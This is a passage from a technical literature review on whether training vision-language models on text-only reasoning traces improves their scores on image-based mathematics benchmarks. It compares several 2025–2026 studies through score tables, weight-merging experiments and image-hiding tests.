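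The first stage is necessary because the teacher's feedback is only useful on text that the teacher might plausibly have written. An untrained student produces text unfamiliar to the teacher, whose predictions are then too diffuse to guide the student. Bousselham and colleagues report that the feedback gave no meaningful guidance without the first stage. With it, the combined method clearly outperformed reinforcement learning alone on image benchmarks. Both methods use text, so the comparison doesn't test text against images.

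The teacher never receives a picture, so its feedback, like text traces, cannot reward the model for returning to the visual tokens. In Bousselham and colleagues' geometry example, the trained model reflects on its reasoning rather than on the figure when it considers a difficult method and then drops it for a more direct one.

### Text against images in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers needs no teacher to write traces, which removes one of the differences that made Virgo's datasets hard to compare. In *LMM-R1*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B this way on 40,000 text-only mathematics problems, and separately on 65,000 problems with images. They then continued training the text-trained model on the image problems.

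| Reinforcement learning data | OlympiadBench | MathVision | MathVerse | MMStar | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 23.6 | 34.6 | 51.4 | 60.7 | 36.1 |
| Images | 11.8 | 24.7 | 38.5 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 39.6 |
| Text | 15.6 | 25.8 | 38.8 | 55.2 | 61.4 | 39.4 |
| Text, then images | 15.6 | 26.4 | 41.6 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 41.0 |

The text-trained model scored higher on the three benchmarks that depend most on reasoning, though by less than half a point on MathVerse. The image-trained model scored higher on MMStar and MathVista, which Zhang and colleagues class as tests of general visual ability. They also report a higher overall average for the text-trained model, but this seems to rest on an arithmetic error. They give the image-trained model's average as 38.7, but its five scores average 39.6, slightly above the text-trained model's average. Neither kind of data was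 better overall, and combining them gave better results than using either alone.

The two datasets differed in difficulty as well as size. Zhang and colleagues describe the text problems as inherently more challenging, and they kept only image problems whose answer was a number or a multiple-choice letter. At the start of training, the model wrote about 600 tokens for a text problem and about 150 for an image problem. After 120 steps, responses to the image problems had shrunk to fewer than 80 tokens, while responses to the text problems had grown to around 800. The model had learned to name what was in the image and answer at once, which was enough to earn the reward on most image problems. Harder image problems might well have made its responses longer instead.

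In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on the same 15,000 geometry problems with figures. The first started from the original model and the second from the text-trained one. On the geometry questions in MathVision, the first scored 24.4 and the second 29.8, compared with 25.5 for the original model. On MathVerse, the first scored 38.0 and the second 41.8. This is the study's best evidence that text training prepares a model to learn from images, because the image problems, and therefore their difficulty, were the same for both models. However, the second model trained on 40,000 extra problems, and a proper control would have given the first model the same amount of additional image training.

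MathVerse gives each problem in five versions that progressively move information from the text into the figure. In the last version, the entire question is in the image. Comparing results across these versions shows where text training helped.

| Version of the problem | Untrained | Text | Geometry images | Text, then geometry images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most information in the text | 43.2 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 51.0 |
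| Less in the text | 35.4 | 42.3 | 40.4 | 42.5 |
| More in the figure | 33.4 | 39.7 | 39.0 | 39.7 |
| Most in the figure | 32.9 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| Everything in the image | 28.4 | 25.0 | 27.0 | 36.7 |

The gain from text training stays between 5 and 7 points through the first four versions, as information moves from the text into the figure, then becomes a loss of 3.4 points when nothing is left in the text. If the training helped only with words, the gain should have shrunk steadily. The model apparently still got what it needed from the figures but became worse at reading a whole question from an image. Reading the figure once would be enough to explain the gains, so they don't count against the single-reading hypothesis.

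Text training also slightly improved the model's performance in two games that it saw as images, Sokoban and a football simulation. Its Sokoban score rose from 42.4 to 44.8, though doing nothing earns 41.2, and its football score rose from 15.4 to 18.5.

Zhang and colleagues also report the clearest failure of text-only training. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model, to generate traces for the same 40,000 text problems, then fine-tuned the 3B model on them. Its scores fell well below their level before fine-tuning, which they attribute to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. The successful reinforcement learning run used the same questions, so the questions themselves cannot be the cause. Small models can learn from long traces, as Bousselham and colleagues found with the same 3B model, but Virgo's 7B results had already shown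 that the benefits are less dependable at small sizes.

### Larger text cold starts, followed by images

Two projects used much larger sets of text traces as a cold start and then trained on images. They achieved the highest scores among these 7B models, but only one published enough detail to separate each stage's contribution.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ReVisual-R1*, first compared four public datasets by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on samples of 40,000 examples from two visual sets, Vision-R1 and R1-Onevision, and two text sets, DeepMath and OpenR1-Math. The text sets gave much larger gains. But two of the four tests, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, contain only written mathematics, which the text sets teach directly, so the average gain partly measures that skill.

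The comparison equalised the number of examples but not their difficulty or their teachers. Chen and colleagues measured the differences in length and pass rate between Vision-R1 and DeepMath by having a separate reasoning model from ByteDance answer a sample of 100 examples, so the length figures don't describe the traces on which the students trained.

According to Bousselham and colleagues, the visual sets Vision-R1 and R1-Onevision both turn images into written descriptions so that text-based reasoning can work with them. If the teacher wrote its trace from a description, it could recheck only the text, not the image. Comparing such traces with text traces tests the effect of adding images to the training input, but provides little evidence about traces that demonstrate looking at the image again.

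Chen and colleagues then built a text set of 283,000 examples, sorted into ten levels of difficulty and balanced by topic. After a cold start on this set, they applied reinforcement learning first to image problems and then to text problems. Some stages contributed much more than others. The table gives the average over six image benchmarks. The untrained model's average is calculated from its scores on the individual benchmarks.

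| Training | Average over six image benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.4 |
| Text cold start | 47.1 |
| Text cold start, then image RL | 47.7 |
| Text cold start, then text RL | 44.9 |
| Text cold start, then image RL, then text RL | 49.6 |
| Text cold start, then text RL, then image RL | 45.5 |
| Text cold start, then mixed RL | 47.6 |

The text cold start produced 12.7 of the 15.2 points gained. It raised MathVision from 26.6 to 47.9, and later training added less than a point there. Image problems contributed little, even with a method Chen and colleagues designed to make better use of them. Standard reinforcement learning gets no signal from a question when the sampled responses are all right or all wrong. Their method discards such cases and favours responses whose rewards differ most from the group average. With the standard algorithm, image training lowered the average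 from its cold-start level to 45.1.

These figures suggest that text can produce most of the improvement, but the image stage used less than a tenth as many questions as the text cold start. It had either 21,000 or 26,000 (the paper gives both figures). Chen and colleagues had no visual cold start of similar size and difficulty for comparison.

The order of the stages is harder to explain. Text reinforcement learning raised the average by 1.9 points after image training but lowered it by 2.2 points when it came directly after the cold start, where Liu and colleagues found that it helped X-Reasoner. Chen and colleagues think a model has to establish its visual grounding before further work on text. Their result on the version of MathVerse with everything in the image fits this explanation. Text reinforcement learning before any image training lowered their 7B model's score by 4.6 points, similar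 to the 3.4 points that the 3B model lost in LMM-R1. But the cold start had raised the same score from 38.7 to 51.9, so text training doesn't always harm the ability to read a question from an image.

In *Open Vision Reasoner*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scaled up both stages. They fine-tuned the language backbone of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 2 million text traces from DeepSeek-R1, covering mathematics, science and logic. They made five passes through the data at 20 times X-Reasoner's learning rate, and consider this aggressive training essential for breaking the model's earlier habits. They then used reinforcement learning on about 300,000 problems, with images and text mixed. During the 900 rounds of this second stage, the average response grew from about 7,000 tokens to more than 12,000.

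| Benchmark | ReVisual-R1: untrained | After text cold start | Final | Open Vision Reasoner: untrained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse, all in image | 38.7 | 51.9 | 53.6 | 41.1 | 54.6 |
| MathVision | 26.6 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 25.5 | 51.8 |
| MathVista | 68.2 | 70.5 | 73.1 | 69.2 | 72.1 |
| DynaMath | 12.6 | 26.5 | 27.5 | 21.8 | 33.5 |
| WeMath | 24.5 | 35.8 | 42.0 | 31.2 | 44.6 |
| LogicVista | 35.6 | 50.1 | 52.3 | 47.9 | 54.8 |
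| Average | 34.4 | 47.1 | 49.6 | 39.5 | 51.9 |

Wei and colleagues show scores during training only as curves, which rise steeply early in the cold start, then more slowly, and continue to rise during reinforcement learning. The final scores therefore reflect the whole recipe, including its image problems, and can't be credited to text-only training alone. The study didn't include a visual cold start for comparison, so it doesn't address whether text is the better choice. Several perception scores fell after the text stage, and image training only partly restored them.

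Open Vision Reasoner used seven times as much text as ReVisual-R1 but scored only 3 points higher on MathVision and 1 point lower on MathVista. The two projects also differed in their reinforcement learning, so even the 3 points may not come from the extra traces. In both projects, scores roughly doubled on MathVision, which has competition problems, but rose by less than 5 points on MathVista. Virgo's gains were also large on problems that need long reasoning and small on others.

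### Comparing scores between studies

Three of these groups started from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and measured it before training. Their results often differ, though they should agree.

| Benchmark | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 25.0 | 26.6 | 25.5 |
| MathVista | 62.8 | 68.2 | 69.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.7 | 42.5 | – |
| DynaMath | – | 12.6 | 21.8 |
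| LogicVista | – | 35.6 | 47.9 |

The gap on LogicVista is 12 points, larger than most of the gains in this literature. X-Reasoner's final MathVista score is 69.0, which is 6.2 points above its own baseline but no higher than the score Wei and colleagues measured for the untrained model. Prompts, length limits and the software that extracts answers can all affect a score. A trained model may also gain partly because it fits a particular test procedure better, for instance by putting its answer where the scoring program expects it. Gains within one study are still meaningful, but models from different studies can be meaningfully ranked only if the same team ran both.

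MathVision is the exception, since the three groups' scores for the untrained model are within two points of each other. The scores after text-only training still differ widely. X-Reasoner reached 29.6 with 114,000 traces and further reinforcement learning, while ReVisual-R1 reached 47.9 after its cold start on 283,000. Two and a half times as much data seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. ReVisual-R1's examples were probably harder, and X-Reasoner had to finish its reasoning within 4,096 tokens, about a third of the length that Open Vision Reasoner's responses reached in training. The length limit looks like the more important difference, although none of the three studies tested this.

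Overlap between training and test problems may also have contributed to the gains. Wei and colleagues included problems from American mathematics competitions and olympiads in their cold-start data, and MathVision also draws on competitions. They describe several filters for the quality and difficulty of these traces, but don't mention searching for test problems. A written version of a test question could teach a model the answer without teaching it to read the figure. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a gain on newly written problems would be more convincing.

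### One model family and current practice

All five of these studies used Qwen2.5-VL, either 3B or 7B, and Virgo used its predecessor. Liu et al. and Chen et al. acknowledge that they didn't test other model families. Comparable experiments on newer models or other developers' models appear to be scarce. This is a serious limitation because the result may depend on something specific to Qwen's earlier training, such as how much mathematics its language backbone was trained on.

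Repeating the experiment on a newer model would also test something slightly different. Before its release, Qwen3-VL went through a cold start on long traces that included visual mathematics problems. Further text-only training would start from a model that already thinks slowly, so any gain would be better evidence of the new traces' quality than of slow thinking transferring from text to images.

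Text-only cold starts have also been used in practice. Wei and colleagues name Xiaomi's MiMo-VL as an example, but they don't recommend text alone as the final method. To limit the damage to perception, they suggest either mixing the reasoning text into the model's earlier pretraining or adding more image data to the cold start. Chen and colleagues leave the best ratio of text to images at each stage to future work.

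## Evidence from weights and output length on why text traces help

The training comparisons show that text traces raise scores on image questions, but not why. The three main explanations make different predictions about the model's weights, the length of its answers and the choice of training data.

### Three explanations and what they predict

One explanation is that reasoning depends on backbone weights that text and visual tokens share, so changes from training on text also apply when a question includes an image. If this is right, it should be possible to improve a vision-language model's reasoning without any image training, for instance by copying weight changes from a text-only model. The benefit should be largest on problems that are difficult because of the reasoning they require, and smallest when the main difficulty is perceiving what is in the image.

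Another explanation is that the model could already reason at length about pictures, but image input suppressed this ability and it tended to answer briefly. The traces then restore the longer answers. If so, the same model should write less about a problem shown as an image than about the same problem typed out, and its accuracy should recover along with the length. A little training should also be enough to bring the ability out. Some earlier results fit this. Virgo's 72B model got all of its MathVision gain from the first 1,000 traces, and Liu and colleagues gained more on MMMU-Pro by asking the untrained model to reason step by step than by training it.

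The last explanation is that text datasets contain harder problems and better solutions, as the Virgo comparison suggested. If so, visual traces of equal difficulty from an equally strong teacher should work just as well. This explains why text might be better training material than images, but not how training on text alone improves answers about images, so it needs one of the other two explanations as well. All three could be partly true.

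### Copying reasoning by merging weights

The most direct test of shared weights uses no training at all. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, a different team from the one behind ReVisual-R1, combined vision-language models with text-only mathematics models by arithmetic on their weights. This works only when both models descend from the same base language model, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The formula for the new backbone is

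θ_merged = θ_base + λ(θ_VL − θ_base) + (1 − λ)(θ_reason − θ_base)

where θ_base is the common ancestor, θ_VL the backbone of the vision-language model and θ_reason the mathematics model. Each difference in brackets is the total change that one kind of training made. In the main experiments λ was 0.9, so the merged backbone keeps 90% of the change from image training and adds 10% of the change from mathematics training. The image encoder and connector stay as they were.

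The table shows results for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a model built on Llama 3. Dart-Prop is a Llama model trained on written solutions to mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces, which makes it the closest match to slow thinking.

| Test | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Merged with Dart-Prop | Merged with DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, mathematics questions | 25.4 | 28.9 | 27.0 |
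| MathVista, general questions | 51.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| MathVerse, most information in the text | 25.9 | 30.7 | 28.4 |
| MathVerse, everything in the image | 16.0 | 17.4 | 15.1 |
| MathVision | 13.8 | 14.8 | 15.1 |

These gains support the shared-weights explanation, because the mathematics models had never processed an image. With Dart-Prop, MathVerse scores rose by 3.3 to 4.8 points on the four versions that put at least part of the problem in text, and by 1.4 points when everything was in the image. LMM-R1's text-trained model also gained steadily until the image-only version. The merged model did slightly worse on MathVista's general questions, which depend more on perception and knowledge.

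The effect is small, though, and it varies between models. Chen and colleagues chose λ by its results on MathVista, so the gain there may be slightly overstated. Idefics2-8B, another vision-language model, lost points on MathVision when merged with any of the five reasoning models they tried. They think it had already been trained on so much mathematical text that merging had little to add. InternVL2-76B gained about a point on most tests, but its MathVerse results reversed the pattern, with a gain of 3.3 points when all the information was in the image and a loss of 0.2 when most of it was in the text.

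Merging also made answers longer. Across the task types in MathVista, accuracy rose almost in proportion to the increase in answer length. Answers to geometry and algebra questions grew to more than two and a half times their original length, while answers to questions about figures stayed about as long as before and became slightly less accurate. The experiment therefore can't show whether the added weights made the model reason better or made it more likely to write out the steps.

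### Perception and reasoning in different layers

Chen and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible by replacing one layer's weights at a time and measuring how far accuracy fell on two sets of MathVista questions. They used the general questions to measure perception and knowledge, and the mathematics questions to measure reasoning.

They first undid the effect of image training in each layer of LLaVA by restoring the original Llama weights. Scores on the general questions fell most when they did this in the early layers, which suggests that image training had put most of the model's perceptual ability there. Scores on the mathematics questions rose. Image training had apparently weakened the model's reasoning, as one would expect from the suppression explanation, although the loss here is in the weights and not only in the response to an image.

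They next undid the merge with the mathematics model, again one layer at a time. Mathematics scores fell most when they restored later layers. The paper is inconsistent about how late these layers are. The main text gives the last five or more layers, while a figure caption gives every layer from the fifth onwards, which is most of the model. The abstract's "middle-to-late layers" is a safer summary.

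In a harsher test, they disabled each layer by replacing its weights with a constant. In the original LLaVA, disabling early and middle layers lowered accuracy by up to 25 points on general questions and 10 on mathematics. After merging, disabling almost any layer hurt mathematics, so the added ability was not confined to one part of the model. Part of the difference may reflect the starting scores, since the accuracy of a model that answers a quarter of the mathematics questions correctly cannot fall far.

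These results don't support single reading, even if they suggest that early layers process the image and later layers reason about it. Every new word passes through all the layers, and each layer can attend to the visual tokens every time. A model with perception entirely in its first ten layers could still attend to the image at the thousandth word.

### Steering the training with DRIFT

Plain merging fails on Qwen models, which nearly all the text-only training studies used. In *DRIFT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried five methods of merging Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a text-only reasoner. All five lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score, from 44.7 to between 40.3 and 42.8. When they compared the weights, they found that the Qwen variants had moved much further apart than the Llama and Mistral ones, so averaging two of them may not produce a working model. The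 failure isn't evidence against shared weights, since averaging could be the cause.

Their alternative uses the difference between the two models to steer ordinary fine-tuning. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the vision-language model's weights from the reasoner's, in the attention and feed-forward parts of each backbone layer. The result, Δ, is the direction from one model to the other.
2. Fine-tune the vision-language model on a small set of image questions with written traces, and compute the usual gradient g for each batch.
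3. Add a multiple of Δ to the gradient, scaled to the gradient's own size.
4. Update the weights with the altered gradient, and repeat.

The main version of the third step is

g̃ = g + α · (1 + cos(g, Δ))/2 · ‖g‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α is −1 and cos(g, Δ) measures how closely the two directions agree, from −1 to 1. An optimiser moves the weights against the gradient, so the negative α produces a pull towards the reasoner. If the gradient has nothing to do with Δ, the pull is half as strong as the push from the data. It disappears when the data already push the weights straight towards the reasoner, and it cancels the update when they push straight away from it. Scaling matters a great deal. When Huang and colleagues added Δ without adjusting its size, the score on LogicVista fell to 25.9.

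They trained on only 4,000 image questions, with traces from another vision-language model, ThinkLite-VL-7B. They kept only the traces that reached the correct answer. Training took about two hours.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse, all in image | WeMath | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.9 | 25.0 | 41.4 | 34.3 | 46.7 |
| Plain merging | 65.8 | 22.7 | 33.2 | 30.1 | 42.0 |
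| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7 | 25.1 | 42.0 | 33.3 | 45.6 |
| DRIFT | 69.9 | 26.6 | 43.9 | 38.5 | 47.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning is the relevant comparison because both runs used the same image questions. DRIFT scored 1.2 to 1.9 points higher on four tests and 5.2 points higher on WeMath. The direction towards a text-only model therefore contained something useful for image questions. But DRIFT is not text-only training, and a pull in a random direction would have been a useful control. Huang and colleagues suggest that the pull may act partly as a regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting noisy examples too closely.

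The useful part is also unlikely to have come from long traces. The reasoner was made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so Δ combines the effect of those traces with every other difference between a mathematics model and a vision-language model. Huang and colleagues tried a direction that isolates the traces, by subtracting Qwen2.5-Math from the reasoner. It averaged 45.6, only about half a point above ordinary fine-tuning, while the full Δ averaged 47.7. They also used Qwen2.5-Math itself as the reasoner. Although it had not been trained on those traces, it produced between three fifths and four fifths of DRIFT's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on MathVision and WeMath.

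This doesn't prove that the traces contributed little, because a direction computed from one base model may fit another badly. Still, the DRIFT results are better evidence that mathematical ability transfers through weights than that slow thinking does.

Huang and colleagues found that applying the pull to the attention matrices alone gained 2.7 or 3.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning on LogicVista, depending on the scaling. Applying it to the feed-forward matrices alone gained 0.7 points under either scaling. The pull may have helped the model re-examine the image by improving what it retrieves from the visual tokens, but it may equally have improved retrieval from the question or from earlier reasoning steps.

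### Shorter answers when the problem is an image

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested the suppression explanation more directly. They gave seven models the same problems as typed text and as black-on-white images of that text. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56% of the problems as text and 30.71% as images. Its responses averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images, where they were often just a wrong number.

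Sun and colleagues, who first released the paper in March 2026, have given different accounts of the main cause. In an earlier version, they concluded that image input "impairs reading, not thinking", with shorter reasoning as a second mechanism. In the latest version, they identify the suppressed reasoning as the primary cause and say that failures of perception or knowledge do not drive the gap, though the title fits the older conclusion better.

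The GSM8K results support the newer one, at least for Qwen3-VL-8B. For the last column, the model first transcribed the picture and then solved the transcribed problem as text.

| Model | Typed | All in the image | Problem in the image, instruction typed | Transcribed, then solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.5 |
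| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 94.8 |

Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94.8% of the problems when given its own transcriptions of the pictures, so it could read the pictures. But it didn't work through the problems when given the pictures themselves.

This is not a general rule, since only two of the seven models in the table did much worse when everything was in the image. Sun and colleagues report that image input made outputs 5 to 19 times shorter, but that range comes from two models, Pixtral-12B (5 times) and Qwen3-VL-8B (19 times). Pixtral's responses fell from 115 characters to 23 while its score rose slightly, from a very low base.

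The wording of the prompt probably contributed as well. It told models to "Enclose only the final answer" in a pair of tags, which could lead a model to skip the working. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19.5 on typed problems with this prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 86.0 for the same model on the same benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 94.9 to 4.5 when the instruction moved from the image to typed text. Image input may therefore be one of several things that can lead a model to answer without reasoning. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might reduce the effect and that their evidence on its cause is not fully causal.

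### Training on the model's own traces

If the ability is merely suppressed, a model shouldn't need a stronger teacher to recover it. Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B solve the roughly 7,000 GSM8K training problems as text and saved its reasoning. They then trained the model to produce the same reasoning when shown each problem as an image, and mixed in the text versions to preserve its performance on text. Training took about two hours on one GPU.

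With the image encoder frozen, accuracy on the pictures rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, close to the 94.09% the trained model scored on typed problems. In a run that also trained the encoder, removing traces with wrong answers made little difference (92.57%, compared with 91.28% when they were kept), though few of the traces were wrong. Since the model taught itself, better data from a stronger teacher can't explain the improvement.

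In another run, Sun and colleagues froze the language backbone and trained only the image encoder, and accuracy still reached 85.29%. This result is even harder to explain as new reasoning ability. The backbone must already have been able to solve most of these problems from a picture, and slightly different visual tokens were enough for it to do so.

The benefit outside GSM8K was modest. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy on questions shown as pictures rose from 71.0 to 72.7, while accuracy on typed questions fell from 78.4 to 75.5. The gap narrowed mostly because the typed score fell.

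These traces contain only text, but the training paired each one with an image, so the result doesn't show that text-only training would lift the suppression. Without images in the training data, the habit of reasoning at length would have to carry over by itself. Liu and colleagues, among others, observed longer answers after text-only training, which suggests that it often does.

### Why pictures of text are a special case

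A picture of a word problem can be fully expressed as text, so the model no longer needs the image once it has transcribed the problem correctly. No short description of a geometry figure or a photograph captures every length, angle and position, and the detail that matters may become clear only partway through the reasoning. If the first description left that detail out, longer reasoning won't supply it.

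The training method also depends on having a typed version of each problem that the model can use to produce a good trace. A photograph has no typed version, so someone would have to write a description first, and the traces would lack anything the description left out.

Even for text, the effect may depend on how artificial the pictures look. Sun and colleagues also tested five models on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, after removing the questions that depended on tables or figures. All five did better with images of the real pages than with the typed text. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scored 70.8 with the images and 53.3 with the text. On the artificial pictures, changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 47 points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Sun and colleagues suspect that models do badly on pictures that look unlike their training data.

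There is only weak evidence on whether image input also suppresses reasoning about diagrams. In LMM-R1, the untrained model wrote much less for image problems than for text problems, but the image problems were also easier. In the merging study, answers to questions about figures barely grew and accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that short answers weren't the main problem there. MathVerse would allow a fairer test because it has five versions of each problem. If image input does suppress reasoning about diagrams, an untrained model's answers should get shorter as information moves out of the text.

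### Which explanations fit single reading

All three explanations are compatible with the model reading the image only once, though suppressed reasoning fits this most easily. In Sun and colleagues' two-pass test, the model transcribes the image and then solves the problem from its transcription alone. Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better this way than with the typed originals. If text traces mainly restore long answers, scores can rise a great deal without the model rereading the image.

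The better-data explanation supports neither side, because it is about the quality of the training problems, not what the model does with an image.

If text-only training changes the shared weights in ways that only improve reasoning over words, the model may still read the image just once. But changes to these weights could also strengthen or weaken late retrieval from the visual tokens, so text-only training could lead the model to re-examine the image. Answer lengths wouldn't show which had happened. One 2026 study reports more attention to the image after text-only training, though more attention doesn't by itself mean that the model corrects what it misread.

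## Tests that hide the image to see whether the gains depend on it

Some questions on image benchmarks don't need the image. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) contrasts an MMMU question that a model can answer from its knowledge of artists with a MathVista question that depends on numbers printed only in a table. Multiple-choice questions also let a model rule out implausible options or guess. Training on text could make a model better at answering without the image, so its score on an image benchmark could rise even if it used the image no better than before. Asking the same questions with the image hidden can check for this.

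### X-Reasoner on questions that need the image

Liu and colleagues ran this check on X-Reasoner, which they made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on text alone. They hid the images in five benchmarks and sampled three answers to each question from both models. They then removed the "text-solvable" questions, which the models consistently solved without the images, and compared the models on the rest with the images restored. X-Reasoner still did better on all five benchmarks.

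| Benchmark | Questions removed | All questions: untrained | X-Reasoner | Extra correct answers | Remaining questions: untrained | X-Reasoner | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 308 of 900 | 53.0 | 56.4 | 31 | 39.3 | 41.4 | 12 |
| MMMU-Pro | 259 of 1,730 | 38.7 | 43.0 | 74 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 44 |
| MathVista | 257 of 1,000 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 62 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 20 |
| MathVision | 448 of 3,040 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 140 | 18.6 | 21.8 | 83 |
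| MMStar | 259 of 1,500 | – | – | – | 56.6 | 59.0 | 30 |

On the four benchmarks with both sets of scores, X-Reasoner gained about 307 correct answers, of which about 160 were on questions that remained after filtering. These counts aren't in the paper; they come from multiplying its percentages by the number of questions. Liu and colleagues removed only 19% of the questions, but these accounted for nearly half of the gain. By the same arithmetic, accuracy rose by about 12 points on the removed questions and 3 points on the rest. Much of X-Reasoner's improvement was therefore on questions where the image may not have mattered.

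These counts are approximate because the two sets of scores may come from different procedures. The full-set scores use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. Liu and colleagues don't state the decoding method for the filtered scores, and elsewhere they average five runs with some randomness. The untrained model's MMMU-Pro score varies between 38.3 and 38.7 in their tables. A discrepancy of half a point would be only 5 answers on MathVista and 15 on MathVision, but a larger one could change the split noticeably.

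Chance could also explain some of the remaining gains. Treating the two models' results as independent gives a standard error of about 2.9 points for the difference on MMMU, larger than the 2.1-point gain. On MathVision, where more than four times as many questions remain, the standard error is 1.1 points and the gain is 3.2. These standard errors are probably too large, because both models answered the same questions and a paired comparison would cancel out some of the variation. All five differences favour X-Reasoner, so a real gain seems likely, but the MMMU result alone wouldn't establish it.

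### Errors in the filter

The filter removes some questions that do need the image, because a model that can't see the image may guess the same option every time. On four-option questions, a quarter of these repeated guesses will be right and will look like consistent solutions. A model that picked at random each time would get such a question right three times in a row only once in 64 tries.

Lucky guesses probably explain many of the removals from MMStar. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 26.6% on MMStar without images, when guessing would give 25%. If the model knew some answers and guessed the others, it knew only about 2% of them, or roughly 30 questions. Liu and colleagues removed 259. The comparison is inexact because X-Reasoner may have solved more questions than the untrained model, and the prompts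 may have differed.

The filter also leaves in some questions that don't need the image. If a model solves a question from its text in two attempts out of three, the question stays, and a model that becomes more reliable on such questions will gain without using the image any better. This would favour X-Reasoner. The filter could also work against X-Reasoner by removing questions that only it had learned to solve from text, even if it used the image when it had one. Liu and colleagues don't say whether one model or both had to solve a question before they removed it, so it's hard to tell which bias is larger. A table of each model's accuracy with the image hidden would show whether X-Reasoner had become better at answering without it.

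Whether a question counts as text-solvable also depends on which models attempt it. In an exploratory test with five commercial and open models, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that at least one model correctly answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%) without the image. When any one of the five models was left out, the share was between 38% and 46%. Two 7B models will miss many questions that a larger model could answer from text.

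The wording of the prompt also affects how well models score without the image. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, 2026) found that leading models readily described images they had never received and scored surprisingly well on the questions. Their scores fell markedly when they were told there was no image and asked to guess. A filter that removes questions models can answer without the image would therefore probably remove fewer of them if the models were told the image was missing.

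One way to avoid filtering is to write questions that are hard to answer from text in the first place. On the questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40–69% of the basic versions correctly with the image but only 5–9% without it. For existing benchmarks, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for guessing with the ratio

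retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

which is 0 if the model can only guess without the image and 1 if hiding the image makes no difference. For the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, simply dividing the two accuracies gives similar results on BLINK, a test of visual perception (0.83), and on the multiple-choice questions in MathVerse (0.85). After the correction, retention is 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse. Gains on MathVerse, which many of the text-only training studies report, are therefore weak evidence of better vision unless the study separates the versions of each problem.

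### Models trained without images

Ye and colleagues also tested whether gains from training without images depend on having images at test time. They used reinforcement learning to train three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same geometry problems from the Geometry3K dataset. One was trained with the real figures, another with no images, and the third with a plain grey canvas for each question. They then tested all three on new problems from the dataset, with and without the figures.

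| Training | Tested with the figure | Tested with a grey canvas | Tested with no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 17.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Real figures (gain in points) | +23.8 | +1.9 | +3.6 |
| No images (gain in points) | +13.7 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Grey canvas (gain in points) | +12.5 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

The model trained without images gained 13.7 points when tested with the figures and no more than 4.4 when tested without them, so better guessing from the question can explain only a small part of the improvement. The gain also doesn't seem to come from learning the expected answer format, because on the 497 questions where the scoring program could already read the untrained model's answers, training without images still produced 54% of the gain from training with real figures.

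Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different team from LMM-R1's, obtained a less favourable result in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K with blank images and tested it on four other mathematics benchmarks. Its average rose by about the same amount whether or not it could see the test images, from 50.9 to 53.2 with the images and from 29.2 to 31.5 with blank ones.

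Their results on MathVerse suggest where the gain came from.

| Version of the problem | With image: untrained | Trained on blank images | Blank image: untrained | Trained on blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most information in the text | 54.8 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Less in the text | 48.7 | 49.0 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| More in the figure | 45.9 | 45.2 | 20.1 | 20.6 |
| Most in the figure | 45.8 | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.0 |

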